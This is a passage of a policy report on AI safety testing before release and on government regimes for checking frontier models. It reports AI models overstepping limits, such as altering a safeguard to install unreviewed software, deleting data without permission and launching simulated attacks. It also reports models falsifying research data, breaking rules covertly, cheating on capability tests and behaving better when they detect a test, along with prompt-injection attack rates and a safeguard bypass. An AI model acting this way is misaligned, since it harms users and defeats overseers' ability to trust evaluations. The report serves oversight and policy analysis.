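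The main dispute is over who controls publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it only wanted to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

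AI developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, especially if evaluators later work for a rival. But this information can be essential for judging a model's risk. For instance, an evaluator who knows how a developer trained a model to behave well may have to explain the method to show why it is likely to fail.

Financial ties between developers and evaluators create another difficulty. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money,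 and that Anthropic admits standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled.

### What a clean record can prove

Even an independent evaluator with full access can only run a limited number of tests. Suppose a model passes all *n* of them. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. For large *n*, that rate is approximately

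p = 3/n

If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 300. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails no more than once in a million trials requires about 3 million clean trials.

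A model that failed once in every million tasks would fail about ten times a day if it carried out 10 million tasks daily. That might be acceptable if each failure meant a rude email, but not if it meant an attack on a hospital.

OpenAI's largest published test of Astra's tendencies used 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to AI coding tools. Astra continued each task in a simulation, and a monitor graded its behaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that an action was part of a broader harmful plan. No run received a 4, so the formula gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the rate of such behaviour, which is about 55 times the one-in-a-million rate. The monitor gave grades of 3 or above, for actions such as deleting stored data without permission, to 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

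The calculation also assumes that the monitor detects every failure and that the trials are independent. Testers who run 300 slightly different versions of one scenario may learn little more than they would from running a few.

The most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 routine tasks but in 12% of unusual ones, and testers use only routine tasks. If 1% of tasks in real use are unusual, the model's overall failure rate there is about 0.12%, or 120 times the rate in the tests. AISI recorded 60 attacks in 499 runs, so a 12% failure rate is realistic for at least one situation. With clearer instructions the rate fell to 0.4%, so testers who tried only those instructions would have measured a failure rate 30 times lower.

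OpenAI checked how realistic its coding simulation was by asking another model to pick the original from each pair of original and simulated runs. The model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI still warns that its employees use AI differently from its customers. More generally, Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that he finds it "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" about other settings. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops.

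The formula is even less useful for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. They keep trying, and they can reuse whatever works. The security company Gray Swan tested attacks that are hidden in material such as web pages and try to make a model disobey its user. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can make more than 15 attempts.

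### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that special training had reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of test runs. They also found that models broke fewer rules when they believed they were in a test, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

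Newer models recognise tests more often. When Apollo tested Astra in 2026, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%. Rates were much lower in OpenAI's coding simulation, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because those tasks came from real work. These figures include only awareness that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures may understate how often Astra recognises tests.

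Apollo also tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research project. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would cause. By the formula, 20,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification. But Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because Astra recognised so many tests as tests and Apollo had so little time.

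Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's simulated internet was real, and may have attacked only because it correctly judged that nobody would be hurt. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published the system card. It pointed out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised action. A model that attacks real systems because it mistakes them for a test is still dangerous.

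Researchers can partly correct for models recognizing tests. When OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, it removed every task in which either model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Recognition that the models wrote down therefore does not explain the improvement, but OpenAI could not rule out recognition that they did not write down.

### When the measurement fails

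Cheating by a model can make a capability test almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

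| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on evidence from the company under review. An authority that required a time horizon below, say, 50 hours could not have reliably determined whether the model met that limit.

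### A check that changed a decision

Imperfect tests can still stop a release, as OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did. Testers needed far less evidence for this decision than they would have needed to prove the model safe, because a few confirmed failures show that a problem exists, while thousands of passed tests may miss it. If a model misbehaves even when it might suspect it is being tested, there is little reason to expect it to behave better elsewhere, unless it misbehaved because it thought the situation was unreal.

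However, OpenAI had released Astra despite some similar findings. Astra's system card included AISI's simulated attacks and a case from the coding simulation in which Astra altered a safeguard so it could install unreviewed software. The difference may be that Astra did better than its predecessor on most of OpenAI's behavioural tests, while GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly less honest than its own predecessor.

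Comparing each model with the last cancels out some of the errors, because testers can give both the same tests. But even if each model behaves better than the last, the public can end up worse off if capabilities grow faster than behaviour improves. Astra had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's hacking challenges. If each lapse by Astra could do more than twice as much damage as one by Sol, the expected harm would rise. An authority would therefore need a fixed limit on risk as well as a comparison.

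### What a pass permits

A pass should reassure an authority more when the check catches a larger share of unsafe models. In the earlier cost example, 1% of models were unsafe and the check wrongly blocked 5% of safe ones. The table shows the chance that a model that passes is unsafe.

| Share of unsafe models the check catches | Chance that a model is unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95% |
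| 60% | 0.42% |
| 95% | 0.05% |

If models behave well only because they recognise the tests, reality could be close to the top row, where a pass is hardly any evidence of safety. Too few catastrophes have occurred to establish which row applies to frontier AI.

A pass can justify releasing the version testers examined, to the kinds of users they considered, with the same safeguards, tools and computing limits. It does not justify publishing the weights of a model that passed because of its monitors, and it does not show that the model is safe for a purpose nobody tested.

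Even a justified pass goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, OpenAI does not monitor Astra for unauthorised behaviour in one of its programming interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. If OpenAI removed that restriction, its original reason for not monitoring would no longer hold.

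Testers also make mistakes. OpenAI misconfigured Astra's health evaluations and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them. An authority would need the power to reopen an approval if it discovered a similar mistake in a test of dangerous capabilities.

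## Which governments check models before release, and can any of them stop one?

By December 2026, China was the only government in the table below that normally made companies wait for official acceptance before releasing a new model to the public. The European Union can restrict a model, but developers don't need its permission to release one. The United States relies on voluntary testing, although in June 2026 it made Anthropic suspend a model that was already in use.

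| Regime | What triggers the check | When it happens | Who checks | What they examine | Can the government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | A public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Before launch | The provider, then the internet regulator | Training data, answers to test questions, safeguards | Yes, by not accepting the filing |
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or designation by the European Commission | Notice often comes during training, and a report by the time of release | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission can follow up | Severe risks, such as help with weapons and loss of control | It has no approval step, but can restrict or withdraw a model |
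| United States (federal) | The developer volunteers a model with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Mainly cyber capabilities | Not under the voluntary scheme; it has used export controls to suspend access |
| California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | By the time of release | The developer | Catastrophic risks, under the developer's own published framework | No |
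| United Kingdom | The developer agrees to a test | Before or after release | The AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | No |

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, the filing works much like a licence, because officials review the documents, may test the model themselves, and expect the company to wait for their acceptance before it launches.

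A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes what the assessment should cover. The provider inspects samples of its training data and rejects sources that contain too much illegal material. It then tests the model's answers with three sets of questions.

| Questions | Minimum number in the set | Minimum number tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
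| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The last set prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

Most of the 31 risks concern what a model writes. They include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's privacy or reputation, and content that threatens the political system. A few concern accuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not specifically mention help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control.

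The pass marks are also better suited to controlling content than to preventing catastrophes. A model that gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions would still pass. That may be tolerable if the provider can block similar answers later, but not if one of the answers helps someone start an epidemic.

The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Officials can evidently process many applications, but these totals don't measure how many unsafe models they stopped or how many companies gave up. Companies that build an app on somebody else's filed model can use a simpler registration process.

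The CAC issued requirements on loss of control in 2026, but the question sets above don't measure it. The filing rules also apply only to public services, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing. China has the firmest control over release in the table, but its published pass marks give little evidence about the dangers that most worry supporters of frontier AI licensing.

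### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model months before it is finished, but the developer can keep training while the Commission considers the notice.

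The Act also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show they comply, explains how to do this. Signatories assess four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise not to release a model that does not meet them. In many cases, they must also use independent evaluators.

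Signatories put the results in a model report, which resembles a safety case. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and describes the tests and safeguards. Signatories should normally send it to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report first and take up to 15 more business days to send the full version.

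These duties require developers to do substantial work before release, but they do not require the Commission to approve the model. If the AI Office received a report on the morning of a launch, it would have little time to check the evidence before customers started using the model.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

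The EU combines notification before release with reactive enforcement afterwards. This works best for models offered as online services, because an order to recall published weights would not remove them from private computers. Restricting a model in Europe also would not protect Europeans from someone who used it elsewhere to launch a cyberattack or release a pathogen.

### The American voluntary framework

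President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

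A participating developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so a developer can decline to take part, or can release a model even if it worries the testers.

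Early access could still be useful. If officials learn that a model can find flaws in hospital software, they can help hospitals repair the flaws before criminals get the model. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. This benefit depends on 30 days being long enough. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to Gizmodo.

The order deals with misuse mainly after it happens, by directing the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The threat of prosecution might deter a criminal, but not a model that attacks a network by itself.

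The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three ways a dangerous model could get past the scheme. Its developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or officials might have too little time to find the danger. The cyber benchmark, for example, makes the definition too narrow because it could miss a model that is excellent at designing pathogens but only average at hacking.

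The government finished the framework by early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release.

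These precautions reduce the risk of theft during the review and may limit internal deployment. But a review of a nearly finished model comes too late to prevent an accident during training. Testing an earlier version would give officials more time, although they might have to repeat the tests on the released version.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap in a safety check, since nobody can reverse the release of an open model. The exclusion is easier to understand as industrial policy, because open models help American companies compete and a mandatory delay could discourage their release.

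### Secret rules

The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since they could help attackers and developers who want to train for the test. It has weaker reasons to hide the procedure. Companies need to know which models to submit, and the public can't judge a check without knowing who runs it and what happens after a bad result.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework's details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies for the text, the list of participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmarks.

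The lawsuit led to an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but would not name the companies taking part.

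Secrecy matters more because the NSA helps set the threshold for covered models and then decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside this process has both the expertise and the access to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already work on classified projects and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

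Liu's proposal would take more time and money, and the research centres would still depend on government funding. But it would give a second group of experts a chance to notice a badly designed test while keeping the questions unpublished.

### The June suspension

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took much stronger action under a different law. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to comply. The department relied on export-control powers it had never used to control access to an AI model. Anthropic suspended public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide.

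According to allegations in a lawsuit, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The episode suggests the American government can stop an online model very quickly when the developer is within its reach. It did not need a licensing law to do so. But the suspension came after release, too late to prevent any harm the model had already caused.

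Nobody published the evidence for the suspension or the conditions for ending it, so outsiders can't tell whether the emergency decision was well founded or a response to a false alarm. It is also unclear whether courts would uphold the same use of export controls if a developer challenged it.

The threat of another suspension may pressure developers to take part in the voluntary framework, even without a licensing law. Developers who know that officials can disrupt a launch have a reason to show them the model first, but they would have to guess which results might lead to another order. Protect Democracy alleges that, later in June, OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners vetted by the government.

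### Testing agreements and other federal measures

Separate testing agreements predate the order. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

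The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time the last three developers joined, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supplied versions with weaker safeguards. The newer agreements allow tests in classified environments.

The centre gets better access than many outside evaluators, but the agreements do not give it a veto. They also do not cover every leading developer. Meta, for example, is not among the five. The Congressional Research Service says the original agreements did not require the centre to make its tests public.

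The centre has since weakened. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about political influence. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

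Its name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in many official communications. The new name does not mean the centre tests a different kind of technology.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies recommend that developers assess the risks before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and proceed only if their leaders are satisfied, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also advise developers to expect AI agents to find mistakes in the systems meant to contain them. This advice addresses the training accidents that the 30-day review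 would miss, but developers still decide whether to proceed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. Executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it with Trump on 29 September. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* says the accord calls for internal checks, risk assessments and outside reviews, but seems to have no legal force. The Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

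Five days later, the president set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. The announcement gave it no role in enforcing the Accord. It has 120 days to study AI risks and recommend federal action, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If that period began with the announcement, the recommendations are due at the start of February 2027.

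### A mandatory review in Congress

The American AI Security Act would go much further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

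The NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government did not finish in time.

Testers would need six weeks to discover that the hypothetical model Heron could help a novice make a pathogen. A 30-day review that began on 1 March would end before they found the danger. With the extension, they would find it on 12 April, more than two weeks before the deadline, and could recommend safeguards. If finding it took ten weeks, Heron could reach the public before they finished.

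The bill therefore combines a waiting period with approval. The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but it could let dangerous models through if the NSA is short of staff. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the agency enough experts or by allowing longer extensions when early test results are worrying.

Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack capacity and security clearances. Gottheimer's bill was still in House committees when MeriTalk wrote about it in November. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service mentions other proposals, including a bill on AI and civil rights that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

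### American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

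*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to learn more about AI before adopting stricter policies. Companies design their own precautions and disclose evidence for them, while government bodies get more power to verify the companies' claims. This avoids making early ideas about testing into fixed legal requirements, but it also means a company can comply with the reporting rules and still release a model that an independent expert would consider dangerous.

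SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal deployment. California could therefore learn about a powerful model before its release, but the law gives the state no general power to stop the developer from using it.

New York came closer to a ban with the legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed a licence. They would have judged the risk first, and the state could have sued if it disagreed. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and relies mainly on safety frameworks and incident reports.

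Illinois has taken the same approach with SB 315. Singer and colleagues name Illinois and New York as states whose frameworks took inspiration from SB 53. Similar rules across several states make compliance simpler for developers, but they also leave the states with a similar weakness, because disclosure alone can't stop a model from being released.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models or developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would get some protection in lawsuits. A certifier could deny a developer that protection but could not stop it from releasing a model. The scheme resembles Ball's proposal for private governance.

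### Britain and Australia

The UK's AI Security Institute has more money than the American centre and publishes some of its findings, but it has no statutory power to demand a model or block its release. It tested GPT-6 Astra and found simulated attacks that OpenAI's own exercise had missed, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the model.

Voluntary access can produce better evidence than a badly designed legal requirement, because a developer that trusts the institute may provide unreleased models and explain how they work. But the developer can also refuse, so the arrangement is less dependable when testers find something embarrassing or ask for more time before a commercially important launch.

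Australia has not passed a law requiring safety checks before a model is released. Its government consulted in 2024 on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would have required developers to test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. The consultation paper suggested applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The proposal never became a bill, and the National AI Plan of December 2025 set it aside in favour of existing laws.

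### What company policies add

Developers can impose stricter checks on themselves than governments do. For example, an internal check at OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models, a stage that most of the government checks described here do not cover.

A company that writes its own safety policy also judges the evidence and can change the rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

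OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Such exceptions are reasonable if a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway. But each developer has to judge how close its rivals are and how careful they will be. If several developers each believe the others will continue, they may all continue, even if they would all prefer to pause.

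SB 53 makes these policies partly enforceable, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

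## What do checks before release cost, and can they be combined with later enforcement?

Checks that catch dangerous models also delay safe ones and give officials power they could abuse. Several American proposals try to limit these problems by combining some checking before release with incident reports, lawsuits or penalties afterwards.

### Delay

The voluntary American review lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months.

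If a closed developer waits 30 days and its open-weight competitors don't, a four-month lead shrinks to about three months. A 90-day wait would leave one month. A 30-day review alone is therefore unlikely to let open-weight developers catch up, but a 90-day review might nearly do so.

The comparison does not show that a 30-day delay does little harm. A developer's closest rival may be another closed developer that is only weeks behind. A developer that volunteers for a review could lose its lead to a rival that doesn't, though neither gains on the other if both have to wait. The four-month gap may also be wider or narrower for a particular ability, such as finding software flaws. The delay also makes the public wait longer for a useful model.

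These delays need not add up. If every model waits 30 days and the developer trains the next one in the meantime, the tenth model is 30 days late, not 300. A check on internal deployment could cause longer delays, because developers use their models to build the next ones and each wait might slow down the following model too.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) supports mandatory reviews but accepts that government agencies can take years to decide. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia began using it. A legal deadline would prevent such waits but could also end a review too soon, as in the Heron example. Sexton also recommends releasing models in stages, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and power companies could then benefit from a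 model while testers continued to examine it.

### Political misuse

Officials who can delay a launch can also use that power to punish a company they dislike. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, raised this concern about the June order, which lets officials help choose which companies get early access to a model. He said such moves could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Tom's Hardware also reports that the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the decision.

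According to Sexton, the June suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation. The company reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The *Wall Street Journal* article he cites traces the decision to talks between officials and Amazon's chief executive.

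Sexton suspects unequal treatment, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and the government responded to it very differently. His evidence is weak, because the comparison he cites is about coding and he gives no example of officials receiving a similar warning about GPT-5.5. But the government has not explained its reasons, so the suspicion is hard to dispel.

Londoño and Sexton fear the same abuse. Londoño's concern is a reason to keep officials out of release decisions, but Sexton replies that officials can already block a model through export controls, so the danger would remain even if Congress did nothing. He wants a mandatory process with predictable rules, which would make unfair treatment easier to notice and challenge.

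Sexton's argument is convincing only if the new approval process limits the government's existing power to use export controls. If Congress required approval and left export controls unchanged, a hostile administration could use either one. A mandatory review would also let it quietly obstruct every new model, whereas a sudden worldwide suspension attracts attention. Sexton accepts that putting the decision in the executive branch would invite interference from the White House.

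One remedy is to involve the courts quickly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 plan for federal legislation. Senior officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

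### Capture and small companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form an anti-competitive "moat". *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules on 30 November.

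Developers might ask for stricter rules because they believe AI is dangerous, because the rules would burden their competitors, or both. The details of a proposal are better evidence of the motive than who supports it. Rules that exempt small companies and require outside examination of the largest would be a poor way to protect the largest from competition.

Small companies have good reason to worry about fixed costs. An audit at the second of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $1 million. That is 1% of yearly spending for a developer that spends $100 million on training, but half for a start-up that spends $2 million. ARI would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds would protect start-ups, but they would miss a small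 company that cheaply retrained a published model to make it dangerous.

Auditors can also be captured by the developers they check. Some proposals would use independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government. Sexton warns that they could become "rubber stamps" because the developers they audit would pay them. ARI proposes passing the fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotating examiners between companies, and limiting how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer. That limit could not be very strict in such a small industry, since an auditor with five clients paying equal fees gets 20% of its revenue from each.

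### Open weights

A check on closed models may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. If the four-month gap between closed and open-weight models holds for dangerous abilities, an ability that an authority restricts in May could be available to anyone in September. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws that the closed model had found, but four months may be too short to prepare for a model that helps people make pathogens. To restrict such an ability for longer, governments would also have to stop developers, including those in other countries, from publishing open-weight models.

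Liability is also hard to apply to open-weight models. Ball argues that it would amount to strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was. A victim's lawyers could always point to a safeguard the developer could have used if it had kept the weights private. Fear of such lawsuits might discourage companies from publishing even fairly safe models.

In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their additional risks, but accepted that this could change. Models have improved a lot since then, so the question needs to be answered again, especially because nobody can recall published weights.

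### The checkers' budgets

Sexton puts the budget of CAISI, the US testing centre, at $15 million, while the Associated Press puts it at $10 million. The Associated Press's comparison of CAISI with Britain's AI Security Institute implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, a figure that also appears in an early draft of the Great American AI Act.

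If a second-level audit costs $1 million, a $15 million budget would pay for 15, with nothing left for research. If a third-level audit costs $5 million a year, the same budget would pay for three. The larger budget would be enough to examine every leading American developer in depth, because there are so few. Hiring may be harder than funding, since the government would compete with those developers for the same experts. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

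### Approval plus incident reporting

The simplest combination is to require approval before release and reports of problems afterwards. It could work as follows:

1. The developer gives the authority access to the model and a safety case.
2. The authority tests the model, then approves it, refuses it or allows a limited release.
3. After release, the developer has to report serious incidents within a fixed time.
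4. The authority uses the reports to tighten the conditions or withdraw its approval.

Sexton proposes a version of this with CAISI as the authority, and wants its decisions to be time-limited and reversible where possible.

The approval covers dangers that testers know how to find, and the reports reveal faults that appear only in use. Neither would help much if a model's first serious failure was a catastrophe, or if the developer had already published the model's weights. The scheme would also miss harm during training unless developers had to start reporting before release.

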